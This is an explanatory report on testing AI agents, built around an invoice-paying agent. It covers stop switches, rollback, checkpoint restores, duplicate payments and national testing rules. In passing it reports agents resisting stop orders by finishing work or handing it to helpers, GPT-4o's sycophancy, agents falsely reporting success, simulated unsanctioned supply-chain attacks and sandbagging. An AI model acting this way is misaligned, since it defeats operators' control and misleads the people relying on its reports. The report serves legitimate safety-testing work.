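Testers can check for this behavior by repeatedly ordering the invoice agent to stop when it has one invoice left in a batch. The agent fails if it finishes the batch first, argues for more time or hands the invoice to a helper agent.

The company also needs a switch that works even if the model doesn't follow instructions to stop. Engineers can test the switch by replacing the model with a simple program that keeps sending payments and ignores every message. If the switch stops that program, it doesn't rely on the model to stop itself.

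A payment request may still be on its way to the bank when an agent's process ends. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) built a simulated set of online services in which some requests take effect between 40 seconds and two hours after they are sent. Testers should therefore keep the test running and monitor the simulated bank account for some time after the process ends.

Stopping an agent partway through an operation can also do damage. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) interrupted agents during four kinds of multistep change, such as a database update. Agents that simply tried again never recovered. Agents that first checked what had already changed recovered in 25.9 percent of the runs they could have completed without the interruption, but all of these recoveries were in one of the four workflows. In another workflow, a leftover lock file blocked every further attempt.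 Testers should therefore stop agents partway through such changes as well as between tasks.

### Returning to an earlier version

OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, shows what a version rollback involves. OpenAI described the episode in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (both 2025). It finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

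OpenAI's automated evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had both looked good, but some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. No release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable numbers than to the testers' impressions. It later called this the wrong decision. It also suspected that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy.

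Over the weekend, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring revealed the problem. Late on Sunday, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began rolling the model back fully to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

The rollback took about a day, but the faulty version had been in use for roughly four days. A drill that timed only the switch between versions would have missed most of that time. Restoring the old version also couldn't undo the effects of advice that people had already followed.

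For the invoice agent, testers should let a faulty version work for a simulated day before they restore the old one. The old version then starts with whatever the faulty one left behind. If the faulty version saved a note to ignore discounts, the old one may read the note and overpay too. Testers should therefore rerun the agent's test battery after the rollback instead of just checking the version number.

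### Restoring the working state

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, describe a program that saves a checkpoint, a copy of an agent's conversation and working files, before each decision by the model. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier checkpoint and write a note about what went wrong. The program restores the conversation and files, adds the note and lets the agent try again.

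GPT-5.4 attempted 82 engineering assignments, each with several requirements. After each failed submission, it was told the first requirement it had not met. It completed 62.2 percent of the assignments when it could only continue from where it was, and 87.8 percent with AgentRewind. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, the gain was smaller, from 78.7 to 83.1 percent.

The gain depended on restoring everything together:

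| What the agent gets back | Assignments completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing; it continues from its current state | 62.2% |
| Conversation and files, plus the note | 87.8% |
| Files and the note, but not the conversation | 65.9% |
| Conversation and files, without the note | 51.2% |
| Conversation and the note, but not the files | 43.9% |

Restoring only part of the state can be worse than restoring nothing. If a rollback restores the conversation but not the files, the agent works with files containing changes it has no record of making.

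AgentRewind restores only files in the agent's workspace, so it can't undo a request to an outside service. It also relies on an outside check to alert the agent when something is wrong, and a deployed agent may not have one.

A restore also doesn't help if the agent repeats its mistake. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI annotator to review the records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. It classified 35 as fixable by restoring the agents' own state to just before the first error. It attributed another 56 to the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agents would have repeated the error after a restore. Nobody reran the tasks to check these classifications. In the larger of the two collections of runs, the first error typically came 18 percent of the way through. A company that keeps only the latest checkpoint would therefore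 often restore the error too.

Restoring an old state can also destroy other people's work. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) had an agent edit a file, had someone else change it, and then tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy erased the later work in all eight trials. A more careful procedure removed only the agent's edit if the two changes were in different paragraphs, and left the file for a person to sort out if they were on the same line. An undo test should therefore pass only if the mistake is gone and later legitimate work has survived.

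### How a restore can cause a second payment

Even a perfect restore can make the invoice agent pay twice:

1. The system saves a checkpoint in which a $9,000 invoice is approved and unpaid.
2. The agent sends the payment, and the bank carries it out.
3. The agent crashes before it saves a record of the payment.
4. Staff restore the checkpoint, in which the invoice is still unpaid.
5. The agent pays the invoice again.

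The checkpoint was accurate when the system saved it, but restoring it returned the agent to an earlier state without changing the bank's records.

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this and four related failures in five widely used tools for building or running agents. LangGraph and CrewAI save the progress of a workflow, Hermes and Cline save project files, and E2B saves a whole virtual machine. The researchers restored a random checkpoint in each of 1,735 runs and looked for failures that could change the outcome of the task.

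| What goes wrong after the restore | How it could affect the invoice agent | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint leaves out part of the agent's state | Its task list goes back, but its files don't | 67.2% |
| The restored parts come from different moments | It has the approval for a corrected invoice and the uncorrected invoice | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | The manager has since withdrawn an approval | 11.4% |
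| The agent decides differently the second time | It accepts a forgery that it had rejected | 67.7% |
| The agent has lost the record of something it did | It pays again | 2.3% |

E2B avoided the first two failures because it saves the whole machine, but it can't save the state of an outside service such as a bank. Lost records were rare mainly because few test tasks had lasting effects on outside services. An agent that makes payments all day would have many more chances to fail this way. Wu and colleagues also showed that an attacker could exploit such failures in Hermes, Cline and LangGraph, with results including a double payment.

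Recording a payment before sending it isn't enough to make recovery reliable. If the agent crashes between the two steps, its records show a payment that never happened, and the supplier goes unpaid. Wu and colleagues tried both orders in 96 workflows and caused a failure between the steps each time. Recovery went wrong in 90 workflows when the agent acted first and in 93 when it recorded first. These rates apply to a crash at the worst moment, so they don't predict how often ordinary crashes cause trouble.

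The company needs a log that the restore doesn't change. Before each payment, the software records the invoice and a unique payment number, and afterward it adds the bank's response. When the agent restarts, an invoice with no entry is safe to pay, and one with a confirmed payment needs nothing more. If an entry has no response from the bank, the payment may or may not have gone through.

An agent can't always find out whether a payment will go through by asking the bank. Li proves this by comparing a request that never reached the bank with one that is still on its way. In both cases, the agent sees an error and then no payment in the bank's list. It must pay again in the first case to get the supplier paid, so it will also pay again in the second, and both payments will go through.

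Waiting solves the problem only if the company knows the longest possible delay, which few services publish. If requests never arrive more than 10 minutes late and the bank's list is never more than two minutes out of date, the agent can wait 12 minutes and then check.

A better solution is an idempotency key, a unique number sent with a request so that the receiving service carries it out only once. If the agent sends the payment again with the same key, the bank recognizes the key and doesn't pay twice.

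Li measured the difference in 25,930 trials with nine recent models. The strongest models repeated an action in 0.5 percent of trials when they could immediately check whether it had worked, but in 56 percent when the first request was still on its way. Offering a key for every action cut the overall rate of duplicates from 28 to 4 percent. In the remaining cases, the agent had left the key off the first request or changed it on the second. Ordinary software should therefore attach the key and derive it from the invoice, because the model's wording may change after a restart.

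Keys have limits too. *RetryBench* (2026) points out that the guarantee from Stripe, a payments company, depends on how long Stripe keeps each key and on whether the details of the repeated request match. If a bank deleted keys after a day, the keys wouldn't protect a company that restored a two-day-old checkpoint.

Preventing a second payment also doesn't establish whether the first one went through. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) tested a system that kept its duplicate protection but lost the step that resolves uncertain outcomes after a crash. The system still prevented duplicates but left the uncertain outcomes unresolved. At the manufacturing company, a clerk might then see an invoice marked unpaid and pay it by hand.

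The test should crash the agent at every point around a payment, restore it and count the payments at the bank. The agent's own report isn't reliable, because agents in Li's trials reported success in 90 percent of the cases where they had duplicated something.

### Reversibility classes

It would help to know before an agent acts whether anyone can undo the result. Waghmare and Sufi propose sorting an agent's possible actions into five classes. The last column of the table below applies these classes to the invoice agent.

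| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing changes | Act alone | Read a purchase order |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify someone | Edit a private draft after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, known cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Schedule a payment that it can cancel for a fixed fee |
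| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Change who may approve payments |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing works | Never act alone | Email a supplier's bank details to a stranger |

R1 has three conditions. Somebody must have saved the earlier state in full, the agent or its user must already have the authority to restore it, and no outsider must have seen or acted on the change. A log of changes may meet only the first condition.

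The designers first give each tool the class of its most serious possible effect. They can then add rules that lower the class for particular uses, such as previewing an edit without saving it. An unknown tool counts as R4. A company can lower some actions to R1 by saving a copy first, but if the copy can't be saved, the original class applies. A backup can't lower the class of a disclosure, because it can't make people forget what they have read.

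Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. They rated 333 as R0 and 115 as R4. Sufi then reviewed a sample and gave 148 ratings, of which 75 matched the original class, 67 were higher and six were lower. He mostly approved ratings that an AI had suggested, so his review wasn't an independent check. The disagreement still suggests that people can read the definitions differently, for example when deciding whether an automatic notification counts as a disclosure.

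The researchers also applied the classes to 2,158 recorded agent runs to see when the agent would have needed approval. The system included an extra rule that treats any outgoing connection as R4 once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. With this rule, the system would have paused all 29 harmful actions that the researchers could link to an attack, while a simpler rule that requires approval before any change would have paused 18. In 1,209 ordinary runs, the two would have required approval almost equally often, 1,904 and 1,895 times.

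All 11 additional catches came from treating web visits as possible leaks, so they are evidence for that rule more than for the five classes. The recordings also can't show whether a person would have refused the harmful actions.

Waghmare and Sufi also tested the recovery methods. One action labeled R1 saves a set of changes in Git, a system for tracking versions of files. The documented way to undo it worked in ordinary cases but lost information if the user was in the middle of combining two versions. A company should therefore test whether an action belongs in its assigned class. For R1, testers can restore the old state and compare it with the original. For R2, they can carry out the offsetting action and add up the cost. R4 actions can't be undone, so testers can check only whether the agent asks first.

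### Compensating actions

A compensating action offsets an effect that nobody can erase. If a shop charges a customer twice, it can refund one charge. The refund corrects the customer's balance, but the second charge may already have caused a missed rent payment. For this reason, Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate.

The shop can send a refund itself, whereas the manufacturing company has to ask a supplier to return an overpayment. A regular supplier will probably return it, a bankrupt one may be unable to, and a thief will refuse. The same payment tool can therefore belong in R2, R3 or R4, depending on who receives the money and whether the company can still cancel the payment.

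Compensation can fail even if everyone cooperates:

- **The record is missing.** A restore can erase the payment number that the company needs to trace the money.
- **The agent reverses the wrong action.** One of Li's tasks is to refund a duplicate charge and leave the original alone, and refunding the original counts as damage.
- **Circumstances have changed.** If the supplier has already deducted the overpayment from its next invoice, a refund leaves the company owing money again.
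- **The compensation is interrupted.** An agent that crashes while issuing a refund can send it twice, so refunds need protection against duplicates too.

Testers can simulate a supplier that refunds the money promptly, one that refuses and one that never answers. They can also crash the system during the refund. The pass criterion should include a deadline and a maximum loss, because a refund that arrives after six months may be too late to help.

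Wang and colleagues point out that if a system can hold back its effects for a while, nobody has to undo them. If the company held every payment for an hour before sending it to the bank, staff could cancel a bad batch without asking anyone for a refund. Urgent invoices would need another route, and the hold would help only if someone noticed the fault within the hour.

### Benchmarks for recovery

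*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information from one task to the next, reports that researchers had no shared benchmark for recovery in June 2026. Only 27 of the 435 works reviewed included any form of rollback, which could mean correcting an agent's memory, reversing a partly finished task or, least often, undoing an effect on the outside world. Ding and colleagues found no work that reported how often recovery succeeded after an agent's stored information became corrupted, or what it cost.

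Several benchmarks have appeared since, including Li's in September and UndoBench and RetryBench in October. CUA-Recovery, described by Wang and colleagues, places computer-using agents in 2,250 situations where something has already gone wrong. The agents recognized the error at most 44 percent of the time.

UndoBench separates the ability to recover from the ability to do the task. It runs each task twice under the same conditions, once normally and once with a fault. It then counts recoveries only among the tasks that the agent completed normally:

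recovery rate = tasks completed both with and without the fault ÷ tasks completed without the fault

In the main test, two small models completed 83.5 percent of tasks normally. When the confirmation of an action was lost, they recovered in 46.7 percent of those tasks. A newer commercial model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, completed 80.7 percent normally but recovered in only 21.1 percent when it simply tried again. In another test with Gemini and a second commercial model, every service recognized repeated requests, and the recovery rate rose to 97.2 percent with no duplicates. The test used only 12 tasks in simulated services, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. The size of the improvement suggests that a company should ask whether its bank supports idempotency keys, which let a service recognize repeated requests, before it pays for a stronger model.

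None of these benchmarks has become standard, and they define failure differently. RetryBench penalizes an agent for repeating an action without good reason even if the repeat creates no duplicate, while UndoBench's measure of unsafe retries counts only duplicates. UndoBench also introduces just one fault per run and hasn't yet tested a compensating action that fails.

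## What must be tested before release today, and what is left out?

Most rules on testing AI before release apply either to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, or to systems whose use a government considers risky or sensitive. The manufacturing company's invoice agent falls outside both groups. The developer of the agent's underlying model has probably tested the model for dangerous abilities such as hacking, but none of the AI rules compared here would require the company to check that the agent doesn't pay an invoice twice after a lost connection.

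### Four arrangements for frontier models

Four main arrangements apply to frontier models: developers' own policies, a US executive order, testing by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The table uses OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to represent developers' policies.

| | OpenAI's framework | US Executive Order 14409 | UK AISI | EU code of practice |
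|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | OpenAI | Developers who volunteer | Developers who grant access, and some open models | Developers who sign |
| What triggers testing | A new frontier model | A model that may exceed a classified threshold | An agreement with the developer, or a notable open release | A model that may pose "systemic risk" |
| Which tests | Biology and chemistry, hacking, AI self-improvement | Hacking | Hacking, biology and chemistry, safeguards, unsanctioned behavior | Weapons, hacking, loss of control, manipulation |
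| What counts as passing | Ability below the threshold, or safeguards that OpenAI judges sufficient | Undisclosed | No pass mark | Risk within limits the developer set beforehand |
| Who runs the tests | OpenAI, with some outside testers | Federal agencies | AISI | The developer, usually with outside evaluators |
| What follows a bad result | Stronger safeguards before release | Undisclosed, with no power to block release | The developer decides | The developer must reduce the risk or hold the model back |

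### A threshold for hacking

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of its three areas. A model reaches High in hacking if it can by itself carry out a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended target, or if it can automatically find and exploit software flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI must then have safeguards before release, and at Critical it must have them during development too.

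OpenAI uses three kinds of test for its High threshold. In capture-the-flag exercises, the model has to break into a program or computer to find a hidden piece of text. In CVE-Bench, it has to exploit known flaws in real web applications. In a cyber range, it has to plan and complete a multi-step attack in a simulated network. OpenAI treats strong results on all three as necessary but not sufficient for High, because real networks have defenses that the tests leave out. In February 2026, OpenAI still treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

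A high score on these tests is a sign of danger, but OpenAI can still release the model. It must add safeguards, and its leadership then decides, on the advice of an internal safety group, whether they are good enough. That decision matters most and rests on judgment, although the ability tests themselves are fairly well defined. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says publicly that it is doing so.

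OpenAI now accepts a version of Korzekwa's point that a release gate comes too late for harm during training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argues that structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misbehavior. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and is still developing a framework for these practices, so this is more a goal than a requirement for now.

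### Classified tests in the United States

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models exceed the threshold for "covered frontier models".

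Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model is covered and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". These could include companies that run critical infrastructure. The 30 days therefore end when the partners receive the model, which may be before the public does.

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the framework on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. The administration had not published the framework as of September 10, CBS News (2026) reported, so outsiders know its contents only through people who attended briefings.

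According to the people cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they would release, which makes sense for testing the finished product but leaves little time to fix problems. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with restricted staff access and detailed logs. These controls apply to the people examining a model, and nothing in the reports suggests that the framework tests whether the model stays within its own permissions.

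The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Measurements by the AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that this is a large omission. *Updates on AISI's work* reports that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. If it stays at four to seven months, an ability that officials examine in a closed model in spring could be in a freely downloadable model by autumn, with no review under the framework.

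The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that dangerous models could also escape review if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if 30 days is too short. The order rules out mandatory licensing. CADE's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models* points out that the order also gives the government no authority to delay a release, and that outsiders don't know what would follow a worrying result. But the government has other means of restricting a model. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to one with advanced hacking abilities.

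A second federal tester, CAISSI, is part of the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until a presidential order of September 29 replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch, as the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* explains.

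The center already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major models before and after release. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). In June, officials told it to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the Wall Street Journal. Euro NCAP changed the car market by publishing its ratings. Federal testing may lead AI developers to repair particular models, but it can't change the market as Euro NCAP did if the results stay secret.

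The NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, which has also drawn criticism. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centers assess the models and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

### Testing by agreement in Britain

The AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes much more of its work. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it mainly evaluates the most capable language models, in areas that matter for security. Its results describe what a model did but don't certify the model as safe, and the developer decides how to respond. AISI found, for example, that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multistep attacks from start to finish. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain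 attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

AISI has also shown that raising the limit on how much computing power an agent may use changes both its measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A capability threshold therefore means little unless it comes with a computing budget, because a developer who wanted a model to stay under the threshold could stop the test early.

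Public testers may also have to pause testing. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations after the incident in its own hacking exercise. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that AISI was able to resume most evaluation work by October 1. By then it had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring runs in real time and reassessed its test design. No law required developers to wait for AISI during the pause.

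The institute depends on access to American models. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had reviewed them (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). The administration had withdrawn the request by October 11, according to a Telegraph report cited in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Developers can again share models with AISI before release, but the episode showed that a foreign government could interrupt Britain's early access with a request.

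The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) October guidance does not change this. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out practices that AISI considers urgent, partly because risks now appear during development as well as after release. AISI hopes the practices will later inform technical standards but is not seeking to make them mandatory. The British government does not plan to either. In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

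### Legal duties for frontier developers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. The Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. Developers that don't sign it must still evaluate their models, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine any developer that breaches these rules.

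A developer that signs the code's safety chapter has to examine four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- hacking
- loss of human control over the model
- harmful manipulation of people

Before testing, the developer defines risk tiers, based mainly on what the model can do, and says which are acceptable. It must then test the model with methods at least as good as the state of the art, and check whether its safeguards withstand attacks such as jailbreaks. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it, or restrict, withhold or withdraw the model. It also sends the Commission a report on the model, normally by the time of release.

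The code names the four risks but lets each developer choose its own limit, so two developers could test equally dangerous models and reach different decisions. The Commission can question a lenient limit after it sees the report. This is a real check that has no public equivalent in the American order.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, summarize their assessments when they release a model, and report critical safety incidents. The law doesn't prescribe a test or a pass mark. A developer can be fined for ignoring its own framework, but may comply by following a weak one. The law's effect depends heavily on how officials apply it, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and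 abroad.

### Rules for systems in use

Outside frontier AI, governments more often regulate the product or service that people deal with. The four sets of rules below differ most in how they define a pass.

| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | China's GB/T 45654-2025 | Australia's government standard | Singapore's guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of generative AI services to the public | Government agencies | Companies that choose to follow it |
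| What triggers testing | Sale or first use in the EU | Preparation for registration and launch | An agency's work on an AI system | The company's own decision |
| Which tests | Tests that show the system meets the Act's requirements | Questions covering 31 risks, and harmless questions | Load, faults, harmful inputs, extreme conditions | False or harmful answers, leaks, hostile prompts, and agents' use of tools |
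| What counts as passing | Thresholds the provider sets beforehand | Fixed percentages | No figures in the testing requirements | No fixed figures |
| Who runs the tests | Usually the provider | The provider or an outside body | The agency | The company or a tester it hires |
| What follows failure | No lawful sale, and possible fines | The service may not get registered | No stated penalty in the testing requirements | No legal penalty |

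#### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and in August 2027 for regulated products. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively, partly because the European standards meant to supply the technical detail were late.

When the duties apply, a provider will have to test its system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. For example, the provider of the software that ranks job applicants might decide that it may wrongly reject no more than 2 percent of qualified applicants, and then measure the rate. The Act requires a threshold but doesn't set the number. The provider must also keep signed test reports and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. For most Annex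 III uses the provider checks its own compliance, but some biometric systems and many regulated products need an outside body to check them.

Robustness means the system must cope as well as possible with errors, faults and inconsistencies, and resist outsiders who try to alter its behavior. Under the Act, backup and fail-safe plans are ways to achieve this, but they are not compulsory for every system.

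The Act's provisions on human oversight come closer to a recovery test. Where appropriate, the people overseeing a system must be able to override or reverse its output and stop it in a safe state. These are design requirements, but testing has to show that the system meets them, so a provider should test the stop control too. However, the Act sets no time limit for stopping and requires no drill in which people work without the AI. For the applicant-ranking software, reversing an output also wouldn't help someone who had already received a rejection letter.

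#### China's test banks

China's standard for generative AI services took effect on November 1, 2025. It is formally only recommended, but providers use it to prepare the safety assessment they need before registering many kinds of public service. Its figures follow a 2024 technical document, TC260-003.

A provider builds three banks of test questions. The largest has at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including incitement to overthrow the state, discrimination, and breaches of privacy or commercial secrecy. The other two have at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. Testers then draw samples from these banks.

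| Sample | Minimum size | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on the 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers are acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |

No other regime here sets such exact criteria. The last of the three also prevents a model from passing by refusing everything.

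The samples are large enough to enforce the limits fairly well. A service that gives acceptable answers 88 percent of the time has only about a 3 percent chance of reaching 90 percent on 1,000 independent questions. The refusal test, with 300 questions, is less precise. A service that refuses 93 percent of the time has about a 10 percent chance of passing it.

The limits are loose by the standards of safety engineering. A service can pass even if 100 of 1,000 answers are unacceptable and it answers 15 questions it should have refused. That many failures may be tolerable for insulting remarks but not for instructions that help someone make a weapon, yet the first criterion gives both the same weight. The provider also writes the questions, so a service may do well because they are easy.

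Recovery gets much less detail. The 2024 document tells providers to back up their data, models and tools, to have a recovery strategy that keeps the service running, and to repeat the safety assessment after an important update. It sets no deadline for restoring a service and no number of successful restorations. It lets providers decide whether a backup works, although it counts refusals on the question banks to the percentage point.

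#### Australia and Singapore

Australia's government standard for AI requires agencies to test systems for safety, robustness and reliability under *Statement 28*. They must test response times under various loads. They must also use failure testing and fault injection, including incorrect or harmful inputs, and run extended stress tests with unusual cases and extreme conditions. Agencies "should" also do red teaming, but it isn't mandatory.

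A government office that introduced something like the document assistant would therefore have to test what happens when a service it relies on fails, but could choose not to test how it withstands attacks. These priorities protect better against accidents than against crime. If the assistant held personnel files, an attacker who tricked it into revealing them could do more harm than a slow server would.

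The statement sets no pass marks, so an agency could run every required test and accept poor results. Load tests of networks and hardware can also miss the people in a system, such as the remote workers whose backlog stranded Waymo's cars. The standard covers recovery outside its main list of safety tests, in deployment provisions that call for agencies to have continuity plans and a way to roll back.

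Singapore's testing guidance for companies is voluntary. IMDA's starter kit for testing applications, released for consultation in 2025, covers false statements, undesirable content, data leaks, and prompts written to defeat the application's safeguards. IMDA's later framework for agents adds checks on whether an agent completes its task, follows policy and uses its tools correctly. It recommends testing the whole workflow and releasing an agent gradually. This framework is the most relevant of the four to the invoice agent because it covers actions as well as answers. Singapore also has a sandbox for evaluating generative AI, one of several national programs listed in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026).

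### Who is able to test?

A required test protects people only if someone has the skill and equipment to run it or check the result. Qiao and colleagues assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, using 22 indicators and public information up to August 31, 2026. The World Internet Conference, which is based in Beijing, published the results in November.

Most of the countries did fairly well on laws and institutions, but they were weaker on technical safety and evaluation, verifying compliance, and accountability.

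Fewer than 30 percent of the countries, at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reducing risks, limiting permissions and controlling deployment, which form a single indicator. The same was true of reporting incidents and near misses. Qiao and colleagues also found that emergency response, improvement after incidents, and cross-border exercises lagged behind, though a country would need these to withdraw a widely used model quickly.

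The index records only whether a country has public arrangements, so it doesn't measure how good the country's testers are, and it could underrate a country that tests in secret, as the United States now does. Its compilers warn against reading it as a ranking. Still, the finding that evaluation lags behind institutions is consistent with the rules, most of which leave the provider or developer to run the tests.

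Countries can make up for some of this by sharing methods. An international network of testing institutes, whose ten members include the United States, the EU, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, completed its first guide to good practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). China is not a member. A shared guide makes results easier to compare, but it doesn't give a small country access to an unreleased model.

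### Recovery and fallback

One might expect governments and developers to require specific tests for dangerous abilities and harmful outputs, but only general duties for recovery and fallback. The table compares each set of rules with that expectation. A "required test" is one the rules make mandatory, even if they don't set a pass mark. In a voluntary arrangement, the requirement binds only those who join. An "advised test" is one the rules recommend.

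| Rules | Robustness | Access control | Offline operation | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Required test, of safeguards against misuse | General duty, mainly to protect the model from theft | Absent | Absent |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| UK AISI | Absent as a duty, but AISI tests safeguards | Absent as a duty, but AISI tests unsanctioned actions | Absent | Absent |
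| EU code of practice | Required test, of safeguards under attack | General duty, mainly to protect the model from theft | Absent | General duty to restrict or withdraw a model if necessary |
| California's SB 53 | General duty to disclose how the developer assesses risk | General duty to disclose how it secures the model | Absent | Absent |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Required test, with the provider's own threshold | General duty to resist interference | General duty to allow a halt in a safe state | General duty to let people reverse outputs |
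| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | Required test of outputs, with fixed pass rates | General duty to guard against malicious inputs | General duty to keep the service running | General duty to have backups and a recovery strategy |
| Australia's government standard | Required test, including fault injection | Advised test, through red teaming | General duty to plan for continuity | General duty to prepare a way back |
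| Singapore's guidance | Advised test | Advised test, of leaks and tool use | General advice on taking agents offline | Absent, though it advises approval before irreversible actions |

The expectation fits China best, because its standard sets percentages for outputs and leaves recovery to the provider. It also fits the EU code, which lists four dangers to test for and mentions withdrawal only as a possible response. It is too generous to the American order, which creates tests for a single dangerous ability and imposes no duty on recovery.

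The EU's high-risk rules fit this pattern less well because they are general about almost everything. Providers choose their own accuracy thresholds and how to make the system stop. Australia is a partial exception because it requires fault injection and makes attack testing optional, though it too puts more emphasis on preparing for rollback than on proving that it works.

None of the nine rules clearly requires a timed drill in which people work without the AI, or a test in which someone reverses what the AI has done. This gap is understandable for frontier models, because a developer testing a model in isolation doesn't know which services will come to depend on it, and so has no staff to drill or payments to reverse. The developer could still test how quickly it can withdraw a model and move customers to another, which OpenAI had to do in a hurry with GPT-4o. The company that deploys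 the model would have to run the other tests, but most of the nine rules require little of that company.

Financial regulation covers part of the gap without mentioning AI. Besides the British rules that Shelby would extend to AI, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required most financial firms since January 2025 to test the continuity plans for their critical systems at least once a year. A bank that relied on something like the invoice agent for a critical service would have to rehearse losing it, while the manufacturing company could run the same agent without ever doing so.

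## How far can a pass be trusted, and when must the tests be run again?

Suppose the manufacturing company tests its invoice agent even though no AI rule requires it to, and the agent passes every test. The agent may still behave differently outside the tests, or it may have passed only because someone prepared it for those particular questions. The people who judged it may have had a reason to be lenient. Even a sound result covers only the version they examined.

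### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It matters most in alignment evaluations, which test whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance, because good behavior is easier to fake than ability. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains that capability evaluations test what a model can do. A model can't fake an ability it lacks, though it can hide one by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

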